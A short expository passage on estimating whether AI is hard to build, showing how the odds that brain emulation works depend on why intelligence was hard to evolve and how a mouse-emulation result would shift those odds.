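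The calculation is too simple because it treats c as independent of why the step was hard, the fact that matters most to an engineer. Suppose copying has a 70% chance of working if intelligence was hard to evolve only because it required luck, but a 20% chance if it was hard because the brain is intricate at every level. Then the chance that AI is hard to build is 41% if the reason was luck and 76% if it was intricacy.

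Evidence about copying can move the estimate just as much. Suppose someone accepts the proof and puts c at 0.3, so that the chance of AI being hard to build is 69%. Researchers then scan a mouse, run the emulation, and find that it learns a new maze as a mouse does. If this result is three times as likely when copying can work for human intelligence as when it can't, the odds that copying can work rise from 3:7 to 9:7, and c rises to 0.56. The chance that AI is hard to build falls to 51%, even though there is no new evidence about how intelligence evolved.
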